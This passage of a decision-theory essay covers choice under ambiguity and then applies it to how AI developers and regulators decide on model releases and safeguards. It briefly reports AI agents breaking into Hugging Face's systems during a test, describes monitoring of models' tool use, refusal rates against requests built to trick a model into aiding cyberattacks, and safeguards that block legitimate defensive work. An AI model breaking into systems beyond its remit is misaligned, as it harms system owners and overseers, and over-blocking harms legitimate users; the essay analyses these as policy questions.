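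This answers part of the objection. A developer no longer has to claim that 6% is the true limit of what is credible. It only has to claim more confidence in "at most 6%" than in "at most 3%", which is easier to defend. Experts can supply the nested sets, and the people accountable for the decision can choose how much confidence to require. But that choice may still determine whether the model is released, and Hill treats the choice as a matter of attitude, so evidence alone cannot settle it.

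The proposal also depends on what counts as one decision. A thousand small bets on the same ball add up to the large bet, so a governor who accepted them one at a time, each on his advisers' estimate, would end up with the gamble he refused. To follow the maxim sensibly, he has to consider the combined stakes of all the decisions that depend on the same uncertain fact. For a developer, that could mean all the models it releases based on one safety argument.

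## Deciding in stages, as evidence and unforeseen events arrive

People often make a decision in stages and learn something between them. This is easy for someone with a single probability for each event. She updates by Bayes's rule, and when she hears news, she still wants to do what she had planned to do on hearing it. Economists call this dynamic consistency, and people with Ellsberg's preferences may lack it.

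### How a plan reverses

Take the three-colour urn again, with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. Someone draws a ball and tells the player whether it is yellow. If it is, she wins $100. Otherwise she bets on red or black and wins $100 if she is right. Suppose she ranks options by their lowest expected utility and values money in proportion to its amount.

Before the draw, a plan to bet on red gives her at least a 1/3 chance of winning, because she wins if the ball is red or yellow. A plan to bet on black gives her exactly a 2/3 chance, because she wins if the ball is black or yellow. She therefore plans to bet on black.

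Then she learns that the ball is not yellow. If b was the chance of black beforehand, Bayes's rule gives

chance of red = (1/3)/(1/3 + b) and chance of black = b/(1/3 + b).

As b goes from 0 to 2/3, the chance of red falls from 1 to 1/3 and the chance of black rises from 0 to 2/3. The lowest chance is now 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so she prefers red.

*Dynamic choice under ambiguity* (Siniscalchi, 2011) uses this example to connect dynamic consistency with the sure-thing principle. Before the draw, the payment on yellow protected the plan to bet on black, because fewer black balls would have meant more yellow ones. The news removes that protection. If yellow had paid nothing, she would have planned to bet on red and kept to that plan. Her plan therefore depends on a payment that both bets share, as Ellsberg's original choices do.

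A player who doesn't foresee the change can lose money for certain. Suppose she starts with a bet on "red or yellow" and pays $20 to exchange it for "black or yellow", which raises her lowest expected winnings from about $33 to about $67. If she then learns that the ball is not yellow, she pays another $20 to exchange black for red. She ends up with the same winnings as her original bet, minus $20 if the ball is yellow and $40 if it isn't.

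A player who does foresee the change prefers to choose a colour before hearing about the ball. She would then choose black, and her position would be worth about $67. If she chooses afterwards, she knows she will choose red, so her position is worth about $33. She would therefore pay up to $33 not to hear the news first, even though the news is free.

This news could not have helped her anyway, since yellow pays the same under both plans. Siniscalchi has another example in which the information is very useful. To put his numbers in a medical setting, suppose a doctor must choose between drug A, which cures only strain A of an infection, and drug B, which cures only strain B. She can run a test that, under every probability in her set, wrongly indicates A for 5% of all patients and wrongly indicates B for another 5%. The share of patients with strain A could be anything from 5% to 95%.

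| Policy | Lowest chance of a cure |
|---|---|
| Give the drug that the test indicates | 90% |
| Give the other drug | 10% |
| Give one drug without testing | 5% |

She would like to follow the test, but suppose it indicates strain A. Her set includes the possibility that only 5% of patients have strain A and that the test is wrong about all of them. Given the result, the chance of strain A is therefore between 0 and about 95%, and the chance of strain B is between about 5% and 100%. She now prefers drug B because its lowest chance of a cure is higher. If the test indicates B, she prefers drug A for the same reason. The test would raise her lowest chance of a cure by 85 percentage points if she could commit to following it, but raises it by only 5 if she decides after seeing the result.

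### Planning around later choices

In the 1950s, the economist Robert Strotz studied people whose tastes change over time and advised them to choose "the best plan among those" they will actually follow, an approach called consistent planning. Suppose the player at the urn can instead take a safe option that pays $50 on red or black and $100 on yellow. Its lowest expected value is $50, when there are no yellow balls. She would rather plan to bet on black, worth $67, but she knows that she would switch to red, worth $33, so she takes the safe option.

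Strotz described the planner as a series of people, each anticipating what the next will do. Siniscalchi shows that a person's initial preferences among whole decision problems reveal what she expects to choose later, so we do not need to treat her as a series of people. For example, if she would rather be bound to black than to red, but values a free choice between them no more than being bound to red, she must expect to choose red.

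Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider this behaviour absurd in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), a draft of their article *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009). They count a choice as rational if the person doesn't regret it after someone has explained what it involves. A smoker who throws away his cigarettes passes this test, because he cannot reason away his craving. They argue that the player at the urn, however, made up her own way of dealing with uncertainty and can change it. They expect anyone able to foresee such a reversal to stop avoiding ambiguity, though they offer no experiment to show it.

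In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi replies that a theorist should let people reconsider and then accept the preferences they keep. If some people still want to switch to red, the embarrassment Al-Najjar and Weinstein describe is no objection to their preferences. He also denies that the player dislikes information. By choosing before the news, she gives up information but gains the ability to commit to black. If she could commit to any plan, free information would never make her worse off, since she could commit to ignoring it.

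This reply explains the behaviour without contradiction, but it doesn't make the later preference a good guide. The doctor would give up a great deal to stop herself from acting against a test that is right nine times in ten. She values commitment only because her own rule, applied after the result, recommends a poor treatment. If a hospital can write a treatment protocol before anyone sees the result, it should.

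### Changing the set, or keeping to the plan

Siniscalchi's title refers to three things that a theory cannot fully combine: the freedom to represent any attitude to ambiguity, dynamic consistency, and consequentialism, which here means judging a choice only by what can still happen. Consistent planning gives up dynamic consistency, and the other two repairs each give up something else.

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed in 2003 that the set of probability assignments should fit the order in which news will arrive. The set is rectangular if it contains every assignment made by combining the chances one member gives to each piece of news with the chances another gives to what happens afterward. If the set is rectangular and the person updates every assignment by Bayes's rule, her plans stay consistent.

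As Al-Najjar and Weinstein show, the urn fails this condition when the news is whether the ball is yellow. If there are no black balls, the chance that the ball is not yellow is 1/3. If there are no yellow balls, the chance of red given that the ball is not yellow is also 1/3. Multiplying these gives red a chance of 1/9, although we know that a third of the balls are red.

We could add the missing combinations. The chance of red would then range from 1/9 to 1. The lowest chance of winning with "black or yellow" would fall from 2/3 to 0, while the lowest chance with "red or yellow" would stay at 1/3. The player would plan to bet on red and would keep to the plan, but she would no longer make Ellsberg's second choice. Her set would also contradict what she knows about the urn.

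If the person learned only whether the ball was red, the original set would be rectangular and would need no change. So the repair works when evidence arrives in a suitable order. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice should also advise a person whose evidence does not fit that order, such as someone who learns the ordinary fact that the ball is not yellow.

Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff instead keep the plan and adjust the updating rule. Al-Najjar and Weinstein illustrate the drawback of this approach with an investment. Suppose a correct bet on red or black pays $10, and the player can pay $3 at the start so that yellow also pays $10.

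| Plan | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|
| Don't pay, then bet on red | $3.33 |
| Don't pay, then bet on black | $0 |
| Pay, then bet on red | $0.33 |
| Pay, then bet on black | $3.67 |

She pays and plans to bet on black. If the improvement had cost $4, she would not have paid, and she would have planned to bet on red. Once she knows that the ball is not yellow, she faces the same bets with the same evidence in both situations, and any money she spent is gone. If she keeps to her plan, her bet depends on a sunk cost.

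Hanany and Klibanoff's method supports the bet on black by discarding every probability assignment that gave black less than about 1/6. If the player had not paid, she would keep those assignments. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that beliefs should respond only to facts, whereas here the player's beliefs respond to what she wanted to do. Siniscalchi answers that a person who adopts this method has already decided that the past matters. But he shares some of their unease, because the same person could find different amounts of ambiguity in the same information when facing two different decision problems.

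The past can matter for good reasons. In an example that Mark Machina published in 1989, a mother has one treat and two children, and tosses a coin to decide who gets it. When the coin favours her daughter, another toss would still look fairer than simply giving the treat to one child, but the mother doesn't toss again because her son has already had his chance. This defence works because she cares about fairness, which depends on what happened earlier, so it doesn't help a player who cares only about money.

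### Two bets that guarantee five dollars

In 2010, the philosopher Adam Elga used two bets to argue that a perfectly rational person must assign a single, precise probability to every claim. Let H be the claim that it will rain tomorrow.

| Choice | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Take both | Win $5 | Win $5 |

A person knows that someone will offer her bet A and, immediately afterwards, bet B. In between, she learns nothing about the weather. Refusing both is dominated, because taking both leaves her $5 better off whatever the weather.

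Someone with a sharp probability p for rain never has a reason to refuse both bets. Bet A is worth 15 − 25p dollars, which is positive if p is below 60%, and bet B is worth 25p − 10 dollars, which is positive if p is above 40%. Now suppose that she instead has a range of probabilities for rain, from 10% to 80%. Bet A is then worth between −$5 and $12.50, and bet B between −$7.50 and $10. If she considers each bet on its own, Levi's and Walley's rules permit her to refuse it, and maxmin expected utility requires her to.

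Elga looks for a rule that forbids refusing both bets but still allows the bettor to refuse either one when it is offered alone. Using the midpoint of her probability range, 45%, would forbid refusing both. But a ticket that pays $100 if it rains would then be worth exactly $45 to her, even though her evidence doesn't support a probability that precise. Another proposal is that refusing bet A narrows her range, so that she then wants bet B, but this would change her opinion about the weather without any evidence about it.

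She might instead plan to take bet B after refusing A, and regard herself as bound by the plan. Elga replies with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. After Sally refuses bet A, bet B offers her the same sums at the same odds as it would if A had never been offered. He sees no reason why she must take B after refusing A but may refuse it if A was never offered. He concludes that no acceptable rule connects unsharp probabilities with action, and therefore that rational people don't have them.

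Levi accepts that a rational person may refuse both bets. David Gauthier and Edward McClennen argue, against Elga, that a rational person can have reason to carry out a plan simply because she adopted it. A third reply needs neither of these claims. A person who uses maxmin expected utility and looks ahead can work backwards from the second bet:

- If she has refused A, she will refuse B, because its lowest value is −$7.50. She ends up with nothing.
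- If she has taken A, her position has a lowest value of −$5. Taking B as well guarantees $5, so she will take it.

She therefore takes A to reach the $5. She treats B differently depending on whether she already holds A, but holding A changes the money at stake, so Sally would not find the distinction pointless.

Elga's argument is stronger against rules that only specify which acts are permissible. If a person applies Walley's rule to whole plans at the start, it excludes refusing both A and B. If she applies it afresh at each step, she may refuse A and then refuse B without breaking the rule at either step, so she needs some way to hold herself to a plan. This is a drawback of unsharp probabilities, but a smaller one than Elga claims, and adopting a sharp probability that nobody can defend would not remove the underlying ignorance.

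### When one act cannot be undone

Learning between choices helps most when a person can still act on what she learns. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed how this affects the comparison between an act that can be undone and one that can't.

Suppose a town can drain a salt marsh to build houses, and draining is permanent. In this invented example, drained land yields $10 million in each of two periods. The marsh yields $6 million in the first period. In the second, it yields $30 million if it protects the town from floods and nothing if it doesn't, and by then the engineers will know whether it does.

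| Policy | The marsh gives no protection | The marsh protects the town |
|---|---|---|
| Drain now | 20 | 20 |
| Wait, then decide | 16 | 36 |
| Never drain | 6 | 36 |

Suppose the marsh has a 30% chance of protecting the town. A planner who replaces its uncertain yield with the average gets 9 for the second period, which is less than the 10 from houses, so she drains the marsh at once. Henry showed that this kind of calculation leads to too many irreversible decisions. Waiting is worth 0.7 × 16 + 0.3 × 36 = 22, compared with 20 for draining now. Without news, waiting would be worth only 6 + 10 = 16. Arrow and Fisher called this difference of 6 quasi-option value, the value of being able to use the news.

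Part of this argument holds without probabilities. Waiting dominates never draining, because the town can still keep the marsh if it proves useful and drain it if it doesn't. If the marsh yielded at least 10 in the first period, waiting would also dominate draining now. With a yield of 6, however, waiting leaves the town 4 worse off than draining now if the marsh proves useless, so neither option dominates. Waiting has the higher expected value if the chance of protection is above 20%, so a town whose whole range for that chance lies above 20% should wait.

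The rules for decisions under ignorance give different answers in this case. Maximin selects draining now, because its worst outcome is 20 and the worst outcome of waiting is 16. Minimax regret selects waiting, because its largest regret is 4, compared with 16 for draining. So a rule that guards against the worst outcome may not recommend keeping options open.

Waiting also has no option value if nobody collects the evidence, or if those in charge would not use it well. The doctor's test would have been worth little to her because she would not have used the result well. The same points apply to publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. Nobody can recall published copies, whereas a developer that starts with limited access can widen it later. But the developer learns from the delay only if someone studies how people use the model.

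### Events that nobody listed

The town knew from the start that the marsh might protect it. Decision theory normally requires this kind of foresight. Dominitz and Manski (2025) explain in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that a decision maker has to specify the possible states in advance, so the theory covers "known unknowns" but not unknown unknowns.

Savage compared two proverbs, "look before you leap" and "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken to its limit, the first would have a person choose a fully detailed policy for her entire life before doing anything else, which Savage thought ridiculous. People have to work in small worlds that leave most things out, and leave some decisions for later.

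Savage worried that a small world might mislead. A man choosing between a sedan and a convertible may treat each car as a definite outcome, but how much he will enjoy the convertible depends on whether he gets a holiday in a warm place and his family stays healthy. In a larger world, each outcome is itself an act with uncertain consequences. Savage found that choices in the small world could satisfy all his postulates and still imply the wrong probabilities.

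This can happen when a prize is worth more in some states than in others, as in the earlier example of bets on a flood. A small world may hide the difference, because the prize is a fixed outcome in it. Savage thought this was unlikely to mislead people often, but he admitted he had no practical test for it.

A small world can also omit an event. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013 that when such an event comes to light, the events a person already knew about should keep their relative probabilities. Suppose an engineer thinks the next serious flood has a 60% chance of coming from the river and a 40% chance of coming from the sea. A colleague then points out that groundwater could also rise into the town. If she gives groundwater 20%, the other two become 48% and 32%, which keeps the ratio of three to two. If she learns instead that the river could flood because of either rain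 or a broken dam, she divides the 60% between the two causes and leaves the sea at 40%.

Karni and Vierø call this reverse Bayesianism. When new possibilities are added, their rule keeps the ratios among the probabilities of the old ones, just as Bayes's rule keeps the ratios among those that remain when some are removed. The 20% for groundwater does not come from their rule and needs a separate judgement.

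Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue that the ratios sometimes ought to change. In one of their examples, you see your partner, who claimed to be working late, enter your best friend's house, and you suspect an affair. Then someone suggests that the two are planning a surprise party for you, which had not occurred to you. An affair should now seem less likely relative to an ordinary friendship, because the party explains what you saw. Similarly, if damp cellars were the engineer's main evidence for a river flood, groundwater could explain them, and a river flood should lose more probability than a sea flood. Karni and Vierø's rule is therefore a sensible default when the new possibility does not change what the old evidence means.

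These rules apply after the surprise. In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), Steele and Stefánsson ask how a person can plan for possibilities that she cannot yet describe. She cannot control which possibilities she fails to think of, but she can learn from experience which situations tend to produce surprises. A builder doing familiar work may reasonably expect fewer surprises than one trying a new material.

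One way to use this experience is to add a catch-all event, such as "the next serious flood has a cause that is not on our list". People can judge its probability by comparing a bet on it with a bet on a wheel, since anyone can check the list after the flood. They may also have a record of past floods. Suppose three of the last twenty had causes that the engineers had not listed beforehand. Then 15% is a reasonable starting estimate. When the engineer learns that groundwater is a possible cause, she can take its probability from the catch-all and leave those of the river and the sea unchanged. But she shouldn't automatically reduce the catch-all by that amount, because having missed one cause is evidence that she has missed others.

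The outcomes are a bigger problem than the likelihood. To fill in the table, the town would have to say how a sea wall performs against a cause that nobody can describe. Karni and Vierø suggested in 2017 that a person could assign a utility to discovering an outcome she cannot now imagine. That number might represent her hopes or fears, but she could not use it to work out which precaution would be effective. Maximin does not help, because nothing limits how bad any act's outcome might be in the catch-all event, so every act may have the same worst case.

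Some acts can be compared without knowing the outcomes of unforeseen events. Whatever surprise arrives, a town that has waited can still do everything it could have done after committing to keep its marsh. Waiting is therefore still at least as good as committing, provided that the town notices the surprise in time and chooses well. But a town that has waited can't go back and drain the marsh and build houses in the first period, so to compare waiting with draining now, the engineers still have to judge whether surprises are more likely to make them want the marsh or the houses.

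## How AI developers and regulators decide on releases without agreed probabilities

The developer of a new AI model has no record like that of the engineers in the flood example, who could at least count how many of the last twenty floods had surprised them. Before choosing a rule for the release, the developer has to find out whether anyone can defend a probability of serious harm. If someone can, release is a lottery, and the developer can rank it by expected utility.

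### Where a probability could come from

Some industries have defensible figures for risk. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would stop an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these limits with practice in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. Nuclear engineers trace an accident back to its possible causes and forward to its possible outcomes, and they know a lot about how often the parts fail, whereas the worst harms from AI have few or no precedents.

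Researchers have started to borrow the engineers' methods. One approach divides an attack into steps, such as collecting email addresses, writing malicious software and composing a convincing message. Experts estimate how often each step succeeds without AI, then use test scores to estimate how much a model would change that. Its developers have applied it to nine types of cyber risk. The method makes assumptions visible, but disagreements about individual steps compound when the estimates are multiplied. In an invented example, an attack needs four steps. One expert gives each step a 30% chance of success and another gives each 60%, so their estimates for the whole attack are about 0.8% and 13%. The earlier break-even point of about 3.2% lies between them.

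Experts also disagree about catastrophic risks from more advanced AI. NTIA's *Uncertainty in Future Risks and Benefits* quotes a comment to the US government in which OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, described "scholarly disagreement on how likely and how soon such risks will arise".

Developers test their models before release, but these evaluations can establish only a minimum level of ability. A model that breaks into a test system has shown that it can do so, but one that fails might have succeeded with more computing time, more attempts or the better tools a determined user would have. Ziosi and colleagues add that small changes in how testers word a task can change the result, and that a test score alone cannot express a risk, which also depends on who might misuse the model and what defences they would meet.

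According to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, ChatGPT agent got four out of ten questions right on a hard biology test that OpenAI ran in 2025, while an earlier model, o3, got 1.5. That is good evidence of improvement, but even if the ten questions were a random sample of such questions, a score of four would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. None of these figures is the probability that the system would help a novice make a weapon.

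### Limits stated as numbers

A regulator can set a numerical limit on acceptable risk without knowing the actual risk, which is the best reason to set one. A limit also ties safeguards to harm rather than test scores, and lets outsiders compare developers. In aviation, the regulator sets the limit, so manufacturers don't decide for themselves how many accidents are acceptable.

Comparing each model's risk to a fixed limit also shows how risk builds up across releases. Many AI developers look at marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a baseline, which may be the developer's own previous model or a competitor's. If ten models in a row each raise the risk by 10%, each increase looks small, but the risk ends up about 2.6 times as high. Ziosi and colleagues warn that shifting baselines can hide such an increase across the industry.

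One argument against numerical limits is that nobody could check whether a developer had met one. If catastrophes strike at random and none has happened in n years of comparable operation, one can be about 95% confident that the yearly chance is below 3/n. Showing with that confidence that a developer had met a yearly limit of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 such years. A committee that has to produce a figure will produce one anyway, and its precision may hide how little anyone knows. Some harms, such as discrimination, are also hard to express as a probability and a size.

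These objections are stronger against precise estimates of the risk than against a limit. A developer could report a range and compare its upper end with the limit, as a person who uses maxmin expected utility would. The manager's range of 1% to 6% would fail a 3% limit.

As Ziosi and colleagues describe it, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires criteria for acceptable risk, with a safety margin. The margin has to allow for later improvements in the model, tests that failed to bring out its full abilities, and safeguards that users might get around. The code does not require probabilities, so a developer may express a risk as a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros, as "unlikely" with a "high" impact, or as a single word such as "moderate". The developer must also give its reasons for going ahead.

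This flexibility is reasonable when the numbers would be guesses. But somebody still has to decide whether "unlikely" and "high" are acceptable together, and the answer doesn't follow from the words themselves. The ordered scales for likelihood and value discussed earlier have the same problem. Developers could address part of it with the safety margin, but Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' frameworks often omit it.

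### Acting as if the danger were present

Developers now mostly rely on capability thresholds. Each threshold describes a dangerous capability, and the developer commits to stronger protections for any model that has it. Tests do not establish the upper limit of a model's abilities, so developers need a rule for doubtful cases. Anthropic and OpenAI have both used the rule that if they cannot rule out a dangerous capability, they act as if the model had it.

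In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, without having determined whether the model needed them. Its policy required these protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for a model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better on related tests than the previous model, and some outside testers found it different in kind from anything they had tested before. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company applied the protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

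The protections included better security against theft of the model and software that checks users' requests and the model's answers, at first only for help with biological weapons. Anthropic expected some false alarms and a moderate increase in computing costs. It offered exemptions to vetted users and said that it might remove the protections if they proved unnecessary. It also wanted practice in using them before a model clearly needed them.

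This may look like maximin, but maximin could have advised Anthropic not to release the model at all. Suppose, with invented utilities, that a developer has three options:

| Option | Dangerous capability present | Dangerous capability absent | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release with ordinary protections | −30 | 1 | 30 |
| Release with stricter protections | −0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 1 |

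The −0.5 allows for the chance that someone gets past the stricter protections. Maximin selects holding back, while minimax regret selects release with stricter protections, which is what Anthropic did. But if the protections reduced the loss only to −2, minimax regret would also select holding back.

The rule also depends on what counts as ruling something out. If it meant showing that something is impossible, the rule would require every protection for every model, because almost nothing is impossible. Anthropic ruled out the need for the next level, ASL-4, so it must have thought that some doubts were small enough to ignore. By Hill's maxim, the standard for ruling something out should be stricter for worse harms.

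OpenAI followed in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can do research, operate a web browser and use a limited command line, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates the capabilities of its models. In biology, a "High" rating means that a model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, but treated it as High as a precaution. Fortune (2025) reported that the safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and flagging some for expert review. *Risky Business*, by analysts at the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, held up the decision as a model for other developers. OpenAI later gave the same reason for treating GPT-5 as High.

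A developer using the lifting rule would have ignored the danger if it thought the agent probably lacked the capability. Under the "cannot rule out" rule, the developer acts as if the agent has the capability, even if it probably doesn't. This handles rare disasters better, but neither rule weighs likelihood against value.

In February 2026, OpenAI applied the rule to cybersecurity for the first time. It had judged an earlier coding model very capable in that field but below High (*Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card*). For the next one, GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI again lacked definitive evidence but could not rule out that the model reached High, so it treated the model as High. Yet Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the model "hits" High, according to Fortune (2026), which is a claim about the model rather than a decision about how to act. Distinguishing the claim from the decision, as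 Gilboa and colleagues distinguished their two rankings, helps critics see whether they are disputing a fact or a policy.

### Astra and the cost of precaution

The highest level in OpenAI's framework is "Critical". In cybersecurity, one way for a model to reach it is to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, and began to monitor all uses in which the model could act through software tools. A model with these abilities could do harm during development, before a rule that applied only at release would take effect.

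Eleven days later, OpenAI described some of the resulting delays and computing demands in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. Monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Part of this was a response to an earlier incident, not involving Astra, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

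The delay also gave OpenAI time to learn more. In one assessment, Astra combined previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser into a working attack. On 1 September, OpenAI stated in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed the model had reached Critical, 25 days after saying it could not rule this out.

OpenAI nevertheless decided that its safeguards were good enough for release. It would allow advanced cybersecurity work at first only for a small group of testers, and later for more people who defend computer systems. Everyone else would get a model trained to refuse harmful requests. On a set of requests designed to trick the model into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. But an attacker can try again, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would give about a 59%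 chance of at least one success. OpenAI therefore also uses automatic detectors and places tighter limits on accounts it considers risky.

The company used different standards for the danger and for the safeguards against it. It would not treat Astra as safe until it could rule out the capability, but it was prepared to release the model once it judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Some such judgement is unavoidable because no safeguard is perfect. The invented table above represents this judgement by giving stricter protections a loss of 0.5 rather than 2. Under the precautionary rule, a developer must still judge how likely the safeguards are to fail, although it no longer has to judge how likely the model is to be dangerous.

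### What the rule leaves out

The rule considers only whether a danger is possible, so its recommendation is the same however much stricter protections burden users. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would at first cause more friction than it wanted and would sometimes block legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems. Such disruptions can themselves increase the risk of attacks. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and used it to find and fix 271 flaws, roughly ten times as many as with the previous model. If caution had kept Mozilla from using it, attackers might still have been able to exploit many of those flaws.

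Some developers' frameworks do mention benefits, but Ziosi and colleagues point out that cost-benefit analysis works poorly when uncertainty is high or when nobody can put a price on the harms. Leaving benefits out may be a sensible reaction to that problem when precautions impose little burden and are reversible, as most of Anthropic's were in 2025. Leaving them out is harder to defend when precautions take up a fifth of the monitored computing power or slow down the people who repair software.

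A developer also has to consider what its rivals will release, since its own caution protects fewer people if attackers can get a similar model elsewhere. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) reports that Anthropic has said it may lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without them. That makes sense for one company weighing the difference its own release would make, but if every company reasoned this way, the least cautious would set the standard for all.

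A rival's behaviour is difficult to put in a decision table, because the rival may release a similar model only if the developer releases early. Uncertainty about the danger also makes it harder for rivals to cooperate. Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate policy, in which people share the cost of staying below a dangerous threshold. When they don't know where the threshold is, cooperation collapses, even among people who would all prefer to cooperate. Each expects the others to contribute less, so they all contribute less.

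Under the rule, the developer must show that a capability is absent before it can use lighter protections, but the developer usually chooses the tests and decides whether the results rule out the danger. Outside assessors could provide a check if they were independent. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope, and might have been able to block unfavourable findings.

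Some researchers want developers to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Critics can then identify which step of the argument they reject. However, nobody can include evidence about a danger they have not thought of.

### When the developer publishes the weights

Anthropic and OpenAI could apply these precautions because they ran the models on computers they controlled. If a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can run it without the filters and monitoring, and can train it further not to refuse. Release with stricter protections is then hardly an option. Without that option, the largest regret in the invented table is 30 for release and 1 for holding back.

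The developer also has to produce and test the most dangerous version of the model that a skilled attacker could make, as well as the one it built, because an attacker may alter the model before using it. OpenAI ran worst-case tests of this kind before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models. These tests do not set an upper limit on the danger, because somebody may later invent a better way to alter the model, and the developer cannot recall the published copies.

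In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) found that AI models were changing too fast for it to conclude whether publishing their weights added more risk or more benefit overall. The agency pointed to methods for dealing with deep uncertainty, such as mapping out possible futures and making plans with set times for review.

NTIA and the developers were similarly uncertain. Anthropic and OpenAI added protections when they could not settle the question, but developers can go on publishing weights while a government monitors the situation. Under Bewley's inertia, publication would continue because it is the status quo and neither policy is better under every reasonable probability. Waiting preserves fewer options here than it did for the town with the salt marsh, because the government can still restrict later models but not the ones that people have already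 downloaded.

Comments that NTIA received include several arguments that precaution is overdone. Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, wrote that these models' risks are mostly similar to those of other software and depend on how people use them. Uber argued that open models make it easier for companies of any size to use AI. Mozilla stressed that much about AI's benefits is still unknown. This raises a problem for the "cannot rule out" rule, because if a harm counts when nobody can rule it out, it is unclear why a large benefit should not count for the same reason.

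The usual argument for delaying a release is that a developer can publish a model later but cannot undo its publication. This is a good reason to delay the first model that may have a dangerous ability, especially if someone will study it in the meantime, but a weak reason to hold back a model that adds little to what anyone can already download. Commenters from Johns Hopkins University took a middle position. They did not call for export controls on open models at the time, but wanted the government to have controls ready for models with dangerous biological abilities.

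### Who gets access first

A developer that keeps control of its model can also decide who gets it first. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) argue that for models useful to both attackers and defenders, who gets access first matters more than the threshold for release. They model a race between an attacker and a defender over flaws in software. The attacker must find a flaw and write an exploit (code that uses the flaw). The defender must find the flaw, then write, test and send out a repair, which users take about nine weeks to install. Once the repair is out, the attacker can also find the flaw by studying it.

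In each week, a player attempts one step, which succeeds with a probability that depends on the player's model. If that probability is κ, the step takes 1/κ weeks on average, so the average time for a series of steps is

1/κ₁ + 1/κ₂ + … + 1/κₙ.

For example, an attacker with Claude Mythos Preview has an estimated 0.31 chance per week of finding a flaw and a 0.26 chance per week of writing an exploit. The attacker therefore needs about 3.2 weeks to find the flaw and another 3.8 to write the exploit, or about 7 weeks in total. The next table applies the formula to a single flaw and leaves out the route through the repair. Claude Opus 4.6 is the older model, and Mythos Preview is the newer one.

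| Who has which model | Average weeks until the attacker has an exploit | Average weeks until the defender sends out a repair |
|---|---|---|
| Both have the older model | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Both have the newer model | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Only the defender has the newer model | 11.7 | 10.2 |

When both sides get the newer AI model, both become faster, but the attacker still finishes first, and by a wider margin. When only the defender gets it, the defender finishes first. In their full model, Landolt and colleagues find that when both sides switch together from GPT-4o, a much older AI model, to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's losses hardly change.

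In one analysis, a developer chooses how long to keep a newer AI model from attackers. A longer head start protects more users, but each week of delay has a downside. With two flaws, the best head start is 24 weeks, which lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. It is better than both immediate public release and keeping the model from everyone. A test of this result used 150 randomly drawn sets of success rates for each of four steps from one AI model to the next. Some head start was best in 80% to 95% of the draws, depending on the step.

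These percentages are not the probability that a head start is right. The success rates came from five imaginary experts, all played by one language model, so their estimates may share the same mistakes. Landolt and colleagues had no data on the losses from delay, and chose a value from the range in which the best length for the head start was not obvious. They also left out competition between developers. If a rival gave attackers an equally good model in week five, most of the 24 weeks would be useless.

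Part of the result holds by dominance, whatever the success rates are. An attacker with a better model can do anything it could have done with a worse one, so withholding the better model never helps the attacker. If we ignore the downsides of delay, a head start is therefore at least as good for the defender as simultaneous release. This assumes that the developer can tell defenders from attackers and that nobody leaks the model. We need probabilities only to decide whether the protection is worth the delay and how long the delay should be.

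Anthropic's early access programme for Mythos Preview, which included Mozilla, followed this order. OpenAI's plan for Astra was similar, but it restricted only the most dangerous uses rather than the whole model.

Robust decision making is an obvious way to choose the remaining details, using scenarios that include a leak, a rival's early release and a failure of the safeguards. Mengesha recommends it for AI because people who cannot agree on forecasts may still agree on which plan holds up. NTIA cited work on it in 2024, but Ziosi and colleagues concluded in 2026 that its suitability for frontier AI was still largely untested, as was the suitability of cost-benefit analysis, decision trees and methods for weighing several criteria. Its record in climate and disaster planning is encouraging, but attackers and rival companies, unlike floods, might adapt to a published plan.

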